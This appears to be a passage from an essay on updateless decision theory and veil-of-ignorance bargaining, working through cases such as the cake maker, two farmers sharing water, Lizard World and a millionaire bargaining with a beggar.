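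Now suppose each letter has a different number from 1 to 20 on the back. Before looking, everyone can adopt the policy of replying only if their number is 5 or lower, which raises each person's chance of winning to 25 percent. Someone who then finds the number 12 gets nothing, but has no reason to break the agreement, because a sixth reply would only take the money away from the others. Agent 1 is in a harder position once it learns that the cake is vanilla, because it could get some by pressing the other button.

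Different moral views within one person could make a similar agreement. Suppose you are equally confident in two views. On one, what matters is whether you keep moral rules such as not lying, and on the other, how much good you do in total. The views bargain before you know how much influence you will have. You are equally likely to be any of 100 people, of whom 75 have ordinary lives with an influence of 1 and 25 are leaders with an influence of 5.

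On the rule-keeping view, guiding each of the 100 people matters equally. On the view that counts total good, guiding influence matters, and there are 200 units of it, 75 held by ordinary people and 125 by leaders. If each view guides half of every life, the first guides the equivalent of 50 lives and the second guides 100 units of influence. If the first guides ordinary people and the second guides leaders, these rise to 75 lives and 125 units, so both views do better by specialising. Views that favour particular countries could likewise agree that each will guide the people with the best chance of influencing its country.

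The result is a world in which ordinary people keep the rules and leaders break them whenever that does more good. Many people would want the opposite. But the deal assumes that, on the rule-keeping view, a leader's lie is no worse than anyone else's. If that view also gave leaders five times as much weight, there would be nothing to gain from this trade.

#### Large and small universes

Wei Dai has applied similar reasoning to the size of the universe. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), Dai recalls suggesting earlier that total utilitarians, who want as much welfare as possible to exist, should have traded away power in a universe like ours for power in universes with far more resources. On this argument, it would be rational for them to act as if they had made the trade. Dai adds that a total utilitarian may reject the argument for various reasons.

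Suppose total utilitarianism and a more modest view, on which only people nearby matter, each control half of an agent's resources. The universe is equally likely to be small or large. On the utilitarian view, controlling all the resources is worth 1 in a small universe and 1,000 in a large one. On the modest view, it is worth 1 in either. With equal shares, the expected value is 250.25 on the utilitarian view and 0.5 on the modest view. If they trade so that the modest view controls all the resources in a small universe and a tenth of them in a large one, these values rise to 450 and 0.55.

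An agent that had made this deal and then found itself in a small universe would stop acting on total utilitarianism altogether, even though it had learned nothing that counted against the theory.

We could avoid this by enforcing only the deals the views would have made earlier if they had known what the agent knows now. The utilitarian view would then keep its half. But the same restriction would bring back weights of 2:1 for a vanilla machine, so each agent would lose the extra 0.4 it expected from choosing in advance.

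*Universes can specialize* (2026) lists other deals that might look good from behind a veil. People could agree to move some power away from the preferences most common in high-value universes, or to give someone more power in futures where more is at stake for their preferences. The post mainly argues for trades between universes, such as Ngo's exchange of paperclips and staples. These trades can benefit people only if they care about what happens in universes they will never reach. The post concedes that comparative advantage may not matter if everyone maximises a common utility function instead of trading.

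#### How many choices to settle together

The gains also depend on how many decisions the policy covers. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025), discuss a case from Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt in which Jenny faces two choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give a million dollars to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She is equally confident in a utilitarian view and a common-sense view. On the utilitarian view, killing the one is slightly better than letting two die, and reducing extinction risk is much better than helping homeless people. On the common-sense view, not killing is much better, and helping homeless people is slightly better.

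Suppose a slight preference is worth 1 and a strong one 10. If the views bargain over each choice separately, neither has anything to trade, so an even lottery decides each choice. Each view then expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5. If they bargain over both choices together, Jenny lets the two die and gives the money to reduce extinction risk. This combination is worth 10 to each view.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt worry that any decision about how much to include is arbitrary unless one plans one's whole life at once. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that Jenny should bargain over the plans she can decide on now. She can settle both choices today, but not everything she will ever do.

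This limit is sensible for a human, but it doesn't restrict an ideal updateless agent, which chooses a response to every possible input at once. Such an agent can exploit every opportunity for trade between its possible situations. It will also more often be in agent 1's position on day two, carrying out its side of a deal that no longer benefits it.

### When one choice counts for all

So far, choosing a policy has meant that everyone follows it. Oesterheld guarantees this in the cake maker by making the agents' reasoning perfectly correlated, but a weaker correlation would do. Suppose agent 2 follows the equal-weight policy with probability $c$ if agent 1 does, and with probability $d$ if agent 1 sends cake to itself. Otherwise, agent 2 sends cake to itself. If the flavours are equally likely, agent 1 expects

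$$0.5(2+2.4c)=1+1.2c$$

from following the policy and $1.5+1.2d$ from not following it. It should follow the policy if $c-d$ is more than 5/12. In other words, its own cooperation must raise the chance of agent 2's by at least 42 percentage points. Always sending cake to the other agent would require a stronger correlation, with a difference of 83 points, because agent 1 would then give up its strawberry cake as well as its vanilla.

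Gustafsson and Mogensen explain how a choice behind a veil could apply to people who live centuries apart. They begin with a problem for the veil. Suppose the first generation can either save, in which case a second, much richer generation will exist, or save nothing and leave no descendants. If the parties think their choice causes one of these outcomes, they can work out which generation they belong to. No one can make a choice that determines whether they ever exist, so the parties must belong to the first generation. If they care only about themselves, they will choose not to save.

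Gustafsson and Mogensen avoid this by having the parties treat their choice as evidence of which principles govern their society, rather than as the cause. Each party prefers the principle whose choice would be the best news. The parties assume that every generation, past and future, complies with the principles they choose, so choosing a principle that requires saving is evidence that earlier generations saved for them. They can no longer infer that they come first, since they might belong to the richer generation. Causal decision theorists would have no preference, because the choice causes nothing.

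Full compliance plays the same role here as perfect correlation does in the cake maker example. It is a reasonable assumption in a theory of ideal justice, which is about what rules would be best if everyone followed them. A real agent that wanted to use the argument would need evidence that its choice was correlated with other people's.

#### Chances that depend on the choice

Even with full compliance, the parties must decide how likely they are to belong to a generation that may never exist. In one of Gustafsson and Mogensen's cases, the first generation has a well-being of 5 if it doesn't save. If it saves, it has a well-being of 1, and there is a 50% chance that an equally large second generation will exist with a well-being of 13.

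- If the parties give each possible generation an equal chance, and use its well-being if it exists, saving is worth (1 + 13)/2 = 7.
- If they give an equal chance to each possible position, of which there are two when the second generation exists and one when it doesn't, saving is worth (1 + 13 + 1)/3 = 5.
- If they start with the even chance that the second generation exists, and only then divide it between the people in each outcome, saving is worth (7 + 1)/2 = 4.

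Saving can therefore be better than, as good as, or worse than not saving. Gustafsson and Mogensen choose the last method, which ranks policies by the expected value of average well-being. They argue that the other methods can lead to a series of choices that makes everyone worse off.

Their example against giving each possible generation an equal chance has two stages. At the first, the parties can stop, which gives the first generation 2 or 10 with equal chances. If they continue instead, there is an even chance that the first generation gets 11. Otherwise they face a second choice: the first generation can have 3 and leave no descendants, or have 7 and create a second generation with 1. At that point, creating descendants is worth (7 + 1)/2 = 4, so the parties would choose it over 3. Knowing this, they value continuing at

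$$\frac{(7+11)/2+1}{2}=5$$

and stopping at 6, so they stop. Yet they could have continued and left no descendants, which would have given the first generation 3 or 11 instead of 2 or 10.

An updateless agent wouldn't make this mistake, because it would compare whole plans. Continuing and leaving no descendants is worth (3 + 11)/2 = 7, so the agent would choose that plan and stick to it at the second stage. So the example gives an updateless agent less reason to reject this way of assigning the chances.

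#### The same rule in different situations

Real agents differ in what they know, what resources they have and how easily others can benefit their values. Gloor argues that these differences needn't prevent cooperation if the agents choose a rule for helping one another in the same way. Two agents who follow the same rule may act differently, just as agents 1 and 2 press different buttons under the equal-weight policy, but each must actually follow the rule it thinks it is following.

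Gloor illustrates the danger with two imaginary value systems, Straightforwardism and Complicatedism. Straightforwardists want things that most others want. They notice that crude reasoning about a compromise tends to favour popular projects, so they decide not to think very hard about what everyone else wants, and expect others to do the same. But they are comfortable with crude reasoning only because it favours them. Complicatedists want unusual things and don't have this reason, so the Straightforwardists' choice is not evidence of what the Complicatedists will do.

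## Deciding whether to keep the compromise after learning who one is

Once the policy is settled, the last decision falls to whichever party it turns out to hurt. Ada has drawn the upper plot. She gets 10 tonnes if she keeps the water and 7 if she shares it, and Ben has nothing to offer her in return. She might still have one of three grounds for opening the gate:

- She committed herself to sharing before she knew her plot.
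- She made no commitment, but sharing was the best policy by her prior.
- Her sharing is evidence that people who reason as she does will help her, or help whatever she values.

All three can hold at once in the farmers' draw, so they are easy to confuse. When the parties want different things, some can hold without the others.

### Commitments made in ignorance

If the farmers signed a contract with a 4-tonne penalty for breaking it, Ada gets 7 tonnes by sharing and 6 by keeping the water, so she shares. Her choice requires no special decision theory. A commitment can also work without a court. Oesterheld imagines that Omega will copy you tonight and have you play Hofstadter's letter game against the copies tomorrow, for a thousand times the usual stakes. Omega leaves you a book on committing to any action by self-hypnosis. Even a causal decision theorist should read the book, because committing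 to C tonight will cause every copy to send C tomorrow.

It's less clear what Ada should do if she made a commitment and can still break it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines an eccentric named Ed who pays you ten million dollars to press a button that gives you a four-hour disposition to tear out a handful of your hair whenever someone shouts "Eureka!" You press it, go home, and hear your roommate shout "Eureka!" over a jigsaw puzzle. Pressing the button was clearly worth it, but Carlsmith leans towards thinking that tearing out the hair is not rational. Ed pays you for pressing the button whatever you do later, whereas Omega, in the counterfactual mugging, pays only people who would really hand over the 100 dollars.

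An earlier commitment gives Ada a reason to share if breaking it would still have consequences for her, such as a penalty or a worse reputation, or if she thinks she should keep her promises regardless. Otherwise she can break it and gain 3 tonnes.

People who foresee this temptation might choose a policy that requires less sacrifice from the loser. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* argues that reading the veil as a contract favours Rawls's principle of giving priority to the worst off, because that principle gives people more incentive to keep cooperating once they know their positions. The cake maker example involved a similar trade-off, since resetting the weights on day two was worse on average but always left both agents ahead.

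Actual commitments rarely help with a thick veil, because nobody signs a contract before having any values. The nearest real case is a promise made while someone's values are still forming. If Ada and Ben had promised at age ten to respect whatever the other came to want, Ada would now have an ordinary promise to keep, but few people have made such promises.

### The best policy by one's prior

Suppose that Ada promised nothing. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) discusses an agent in a similar position. The agent faces two transparent boxes, one of which contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if a predictor, who is right 99 percent of the time, expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. The agent sees the million, so it would get an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes. It has made no commitment, but it leaves the $1,000 because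 it realises that it would have liked to commit to doing so.

An agent with a policy of leaving the 1,000 dollars whenever it sees the million averages about 990,000 dollars, while one that always takes both boxes averages 11,000.

But "I would have liked to commit to this" can't be a sufficient reason. As Carlsmith points out, for almost any act we can imagine a situation in which you would have benefited from committing to it. Ed could have offered you ten million dollars to tear out your hair on reading the word "Eureka" in bold type. He didn't, so you have no reason to do it. We therefore need to know which earlier situation counts. Puzzles about boxes and coins specify a prior, but a person making a real decision already knows a great deal and has no obvious earlier state of knowledge to return to.

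An updateless agent has a partial answer. It weights each imaginary offer by its prior probability, and ignores any offer whose payment doesn't depend on the agent's policy. It can therefore dismiss Ed, who is improbable and pays for something other than the agent's policy. This answer doesn't settle where the prior comes from.

Oesterheld justifies updatelessness by arguing that someone who had always reasoned correctly about these problems would have made a general commitment to follow the policies that were best before they learned their circumstances. That person would pay Omega even if they had never thought about that particular game. Oesterheld mentions other justifications that don't rely on commitments, but considers them less well established. His argument is therefore weaker for someone who first hears of updateless decision theory after drawing the upper plot.

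#### Gains in the other branch

Ada gives up 3 tonnes by complying, but under her prior she had an even chance of getting the lower plot, where she would harvest 5 tonnes if Ben shared and nothing if he didn't. She values grain whichever plot she has, so a thin veil can give her a reason to comply based on her own values.

However, Ben's sharing in that branch must depend on hers in this one. Omega supplies the dependence in the mugging by predicting what the agent would do, but nobody on the stream makes such predictions. Let $q$ be the amount by which a policy of sharing on Ada's part raises the chance that Ben would share if he were upstream. The policy costs her 3 tonnes in half the cases and gains her $5q$ tonnes on average in the other half, so she should adopt it only if

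$$0.5\times5q>0.5\times3,$$

which means that $q$ must be above 0.6. Two farmers who settled on one rule together might meet this condition. Two strangers who had never discussed the water probably would not. An updateless Ada counts the branch in which she is downstream, but counting it doesn't put any grain there.

She might also ask why that branch should matter to her now that she knows it isn't real. On one interpretation, an updateless agent still cares about every world in its prior. On another, it cares only about the actual world, and specifically about whether its act is right by a standard fixed when the agent was built. The second kind of agent gets nothing from the other branch and resembles a person who keeps a moral rule regardless of the consequences. Someone designing Ada before the draw would have reason to give her this standard, but if she doesn't already have it, its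 usefulness to a designer gives her no reason to adopt it.

### Compliance as evidence

Suppose Ada does update on the draw, but takes her choice to be evidence of what similar people will do. She still gains nothing from Ben, who has no gate to open, so she can gain only if other people control something she values. Generous farmers on distant streams can't help her if she wants only a large harvest of her own, but they might help her a good deal if she wants an old variety of wheat to survive wherever it grows.

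The people who help her need not be the ones she helps. In one of Oesterheld's games, a long list of players each choose between taking 2 dollars and giving 5 to the next person on the list. They reason alike and don't know their positions. Nearly all of them have a predecessor in the same situation, so a player who gives has reason to expect the predecessor gave too. The correlation need not be perfect. If each player's predecessor has an 80 percent chance of making the same choice, giving raises the chance of receiving 5 dollars from 20 to 80 percent. That is worth 3 dollars, more than the 2 the player gives up.

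Once the players learn their positions, the first knows she has no predecessor, so she takes the 2 dollars. The second can work this out and takes the money too, and the same reasoning applies to each later player. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker who predicts people's replies almost perfectly tells you that 18 of the other 19 players in Hofstadter's game will send D. Your own C would then be little evidence of what they will send. Players who had committed to C before hearing any forecast, or who were updateless, would still send C, so the postal worker would have predicted more Cs.

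So the evidence can disappear just when Ada learns she is the loser. She then has to rely on a commitment or on the policy that was best according to her prior.

Adopting a rule and keeping it may also be evidence about different people. A critic of updateless theories compares a human who programs an AI to take some action with the AI deciding a thousand years later whether to take it. The human's decision probably correlates with those of other humans, and the AI's with those of other advanced AIs. Likewise, Ada's choice before the draw might be evidence about everyone who makes rules, while her choice at the gate is evidence mostly about people who are already upstream.

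A thick veil doesn't affect this reason for keeping the compromise. Suppose Ada wants grain to grow everywhere, Ben wants trout, and some trout-lovers elsewhere control good farmland. If those trout-lovers reason as Ada does, her sparing Ben's trout is evidence that they will spare some grain. She is trading with people who exist, so she doesn't need to imagine having been one of them.

Oesterheld concludes that the reasoning behind this trade favours helping only those who use it too, which excludes young children, animals and anyone who firmly rejects correlated reasoning. He cares about them for other reasons. He compares someone who switches to a compromise utility function with an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who lives as a devout Catholic to avoid punishment but keeps the same ultimate goals.

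### Where the argument from the thick veil fails

In the trout example, someone might use the veil to persuade Ada to accept the midsummer rule, as follows:

1. An updateless agent follows the policy that scores best by its own prior and its own utility function.
2. A chooser with an even chance of wanting grain or trout would pick ditches until midsummer.
3. Ada's own prior and utility function put her in that chooser's position. *This step fails.*
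4. So ditches until midsummer is the policy that scores best by Ada's prior and utility function.
5. So an updateless Ada should close the ditches at midsummer, although she knows that she wants grain.

Ada's prior may well include a branch in which a person with her name and face grew up wanting trout. But she judges every branch, including that one, by how much grain it yields. Both there and in the branch where she wants grain, running the ditches only until midsummer yields a tonne less than running them all season, so she loses grain by compromising and gains nothing. She places no value on the fact that the midsummer rule would please the Ada who wanted trout.

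The corresponding step is true of the original draw, because Ada really was uncertain whether she would have the lower plot, and the branch in which she has it contains grain she wants. "I might have been downstream" describes a way for Ada's present values to gain, while "I might have wanted trout" does not, even though the two statements sound alike.

We can repair the argument in three ways, each of which adds something that the veil does not supply. Ada could go back to a time when her values were unsettled and choose by the preferences she had then. The third step might then be true, though she would need a reason to let her younger self decide. She could instead rely on real partners who will promote grain in return. The third step would then be unnecessary, and her weights should depend on what those partners can do for her. Or she could accept, as a moral premise, that she ought to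 count Ben's wants as she would if they might have been her own. Being updateless would then stop her from making an exception for herself after learning who she is, but she would be counting Ben's wants because of the moral premise.

### Knowing which side one is on

In his post for CLR, Gloor objects that distant agents never shared a true original position and can already sense which side they are on. These objections apply even if Ada's values could in principle gain from the compromise.

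Suppose a hundred agents consider a compromise, and fifty of them correctly sense that they would gain and fifty that they would lose. Those who would gain join. If one of the others also joins, this is evidence that the rest of the losing side will join too. But under the compromise, the losing side helps the winners. The agents who could help her are on the winning side, and they joined for a reason that has nothing to do with her, so she gains nothing by joining.

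Gloor also worries about whether people would follow through on a compromise. He discusses someone who resolves to let dice decide which values to help, but who would back out if a 6 came up five times in a row. Although the chance of this is only one in 7,776, agents who reason alike would back out in the same circumstances, so whoever was supposed to benefit from that result has no reason to expect help. A party that turns out to lose from the compromise is in the same position as someone who has just rolled the fifth 6.

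Oesterheld replied that nobody knows enough about the whole multiverse to be sure of losing. This is a good reply to someone who looks only at local results. Suppose that under the compromise Ada's values lose 3 units here, but elsewhere have a 52 percent chance of gaining 100 units and a 48 percent chance of losing 100. The expected gain elsewhere is 4 units, which is more than the 3 lost here, so she should still take part.

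But Ada can have a reason to leave without being sure of losing. If the chance of gaining elsewhere is 51 percent, her expected gain there is only 2, less than the 3 she loses here. In the cake maker, too, equal weights became a bad deal for agent 1 well before vanilla was certain. And if Ada learns that few people here share her values and that those values are hard to satisfy, that is some evidence that the same is true elsewhere. Oesterheld's reply works better against news about one machine or one stream than against a general reason to think that one's values are unpopular or hard to satisfy.

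### Freezing or rewinding selfish values

So far we have assumed that Ada wants grain for herself, or wheat of a certain kind, in every branch. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai asks how an agent could come to favour itself in the first place, and describes three possible designs:

- The agent values certain perceptions of its own, such as pleasant ones.
- The agent has a fixed utility function over the state of the world, which includes a detailed description of the agent it favours.
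- The agent starts by caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

An agent of the first or third kind refuses to pay Omega in the counterfactual mugging, so before the coin toss it would want to change itself. A commenter gives a simpler example, in which you are about to be copied and one copy will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other. You have an even chance of being either copy, so you now prefer the generous option, which gives you 1 unit on average, while the selfish option gives you 0.5. But if the copy that chooses values only its own pleasure, it will choose the selfish option.

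Dai thinks the second design avoids this inconsistency but doesn't fit humans, who are not born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. A commenter replies that humans don't need such descriptions, since a brain could point to the person it belongs to.

The third design matters most for the veil. An AI built this way would *freeze* its values, because making them permanent best serves the values it has now. A human might instead decide that it was a mistake to let observations narrow their concern, and *rewind* to the values they had before. Someone who rewinds to before the first observation is no longer selfish. Dai doesn't say whether we should freeze or rewind.

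If Ada freezes her values, the argument from the thick veil fails as before. If she was once an agent of the third kind and rewinds, she starts out caring about Ben, which is what the argument requires. So updatelessness can lead her to keep the water or to spare the trout, depending on which of her values she treats as her own. Updatelessness doesn't determine which values those are, because she has to specify a utility function before she can work out which policy is best.

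It's also doubtful that humans begin by caring about everyone. Another commenter suggests that infants must first learn what a person is, and then come to care about themselves and others at different rates. If so, rewinding might take Ada back to an infancy in which she had no view about Ben.

### Lizards and open-minded agents

Rewinding gives an earlier state authority over a later one. Abram Demski's Lizard World thought experiment shows how bad this can be when the earlier state includes strange beliefs. The lizards who rule Lizard World reward agents for updating in the ordinary way in *other* worlds.

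To apply it to Ada, suppose her prior gives Lizard World a probability of one in a thousand. The lizards there will give her 10,000 tonnes of grain if she would keep the water after drawing the upper plot in an ordinary world. This adds 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 tonnes to the expected value of keeping the water, while sharing is otherwise better by only about 1 tonne on average. So an updateless Ada keeps the water, even though she can see that no lizards are in charge. If she updated on that observation, she would disregard Lizard World.

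A commenter objected that ordinary agents have this problem too. Someone might never eat apples because they believe a god will reward them for it after death, and nothing they observe during life would show whether they are right. Demski agreed, but thinks updateless agents are worse off because they also have the problem of the lizards. The commenter also suggested that a reasonable prior would give such beings very low probabilities. Limiting how much utility is possible would help too. If no harvest could be worth more than 500 tonnes to Ada, the lizards' offer would add only half a tonne, and she would share.

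Demski's preferred response is *open-minded updatelessness*, which lets agents revise their priors when they notice new possibilities or think further about how to set a prior. He distinguishes being unsure what is true from being unsure which beliefs one endorses. Suppose we have narrowed the prior that represents human beliefs to two candidates, and acting on the wrong one would be catastrophic by the standards of the other. If an AI could discover which candidate was right, we would want it to use that discovery rather than keep following the policy that looked best when both candidates seemed equally likely.

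On this view, Ada shouldn't revise her prior merely because she drew the upper plot, since she had already considered that possibility and chosen a policy for it. She could revise her prior if she realised that she had never thought about drought, or that she had no good reason to take lizards seriously.

A critic replied that we can't tell in advance which revisions are safe. Some being might punish agents for revising their priors on reflection, just as Omega in effect punishes agents for updating on the coin. Demski is willing to assume that this doesn't happen, provided that the resulting theory still gives somewhat sensible results when it does. He also suggests that agents who face the same kind of offer many times could compromise by paying on some occasions and refusing on others, so that they don't sacrifice too much in any branch. The critic answered that the agent must still either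 update or not on each occasion.

A person who has just lost also has a strong motive to conclude that their prior was mistaken. Ada can guard against this bias by asking whether she would have accepted the same correction if she had drawn the lower plot. New information about drought might pass this test, but a sudden doubt about whether the draw ever mattered probably would not.

### Bargaining from where one stands

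A different response is to do without the veil. Scott Alexander, in *Cooperation Un-Veiled* (2014), points out that a king knows he is king. Alexander imagines a hundred men, numbered by strength, who meet in random pairs. The stronger man can oppress the weaker, and a god enforces any oath they swear. Suppose oppression harms the victim more than a hundred times as much as it benefits the oppressor. Mr. 99 would like everyone to swear not to oppress, because the harm he suffers on the rare occasions when he is the victim outweighs all his gains from oppressing others. But only Mr. 100 can oppress him, and Mr. 100 has no reason to swear. Mr. 99 would give up his gains and get nothing in return, so he doesn't swear either. The same reasoning then applies to Mr. 98, and so on down to Mr. 2.

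The problem is that the men know too much about their positions, not that they lack trust, since their oaths are perfectly enforceable. Alexander suggests a variation in which each man's chance of winning is proportional to his strength, so the stronger man can lose. This uncertainty would give Mr. 100 a real thin veil of ignorance. He would lose about 31 percent of his fights, so he would have a selfish reason to support a ban on any oppression that harmed its victims more than about 2.3 times as much as it benefited the oppressor.

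David Gauthier tried to justify cooperation among people who know who they are. In *The Incompleat Egoist*, he writes that Rawls used principles of rational choice to build a theory of justice, while he himself wanted moral theory to be part of the theory of rational choice. As Carlsmith presents the view, each person should be disposed to keep roughly the bargain that rational people would make from their actual positions, provided that others will do the same. People without this disposition lose out, because others can often recognise them and refuse to cooperate. Gauthier also limits how people may improve their starting positions at one another's expense, so nobody can beat a neighbour and then demand payment for stopping.

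Oesterheld's example of a millionaire and a beggar shows how much this differs from the veil. Suppose the millionaire wants concert halls and has $99,000 to spare, the beggar wants parks and has $1,000, and they can save $2,000 by cooperating. Each person's utility is the square root of the amount spent on what they want, in thousands of dollars. The table assumes that bargainers split the savings evenly.

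| | Spent on concert halls | Spent on parks | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 99 | 1 | 9.9 and 1 |
| Bargain from where they stand | 100 | 2 | 10 and 1.4 |
| Choice with an even chance of being either | 51 | 51 | 7.1 and 7.1 |

The millionaire gains from the bargain even after she knows everything about her position, so she can accept it without supposing that she might have been anyone else. She has little need for a theory that justifies keeping it. The beggar gets an extra thousand dollars, but would get nothing if there were no savings to divide.

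Carlsmith thinks this ties people's moral standing too closely to their usefulness. In his example, two men called Big and Little can each create one happy day for themselves or two for the other. Big can also create three happy days for himself by burning Little alive. If Big cares only about himself, he has no reason to bargain, because cooperating would give him only two. Someone who might turn out to be Little would never agree to allow the murder.

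Gauthier's view shares some of the veil's difficulties. His bargain is usually hypothetical, so Carlsmith asks why anyone should keep it, just as we asked why Ada should follow a policy she never committed to. Gauthier answers that keeping it brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association, but an egoist may not care about that.

How the millionaire became rich affects how much more than the bargain she has reason to offer. Suppose she and the beggar each bought a lottery ticket, and hers won. Under her prior, she might have been the poor one, hoping that a rich lover of parks would pay for concert halls. By moving from the bargain to the even split, she loses 2.9 units of utility as the winner but would gain 5.7 as the loser. If she is updateless, she should therefore accept the even split as long as accepting it makes it at least 50 percentage points more likely that the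 beggar would have done the same after winning. She has this reason even if she wants concert halls in every branch, because the lottery determined only who got the money.

This reason disappears if she inherited her fortune and no prior she recognises as her own gave her any chance of being poor. She then has no reason to go beyond the bargain, unless generous millionaires elsewhere are likely to build concert halls or she thinks the beggar's wishes matter in their own right.
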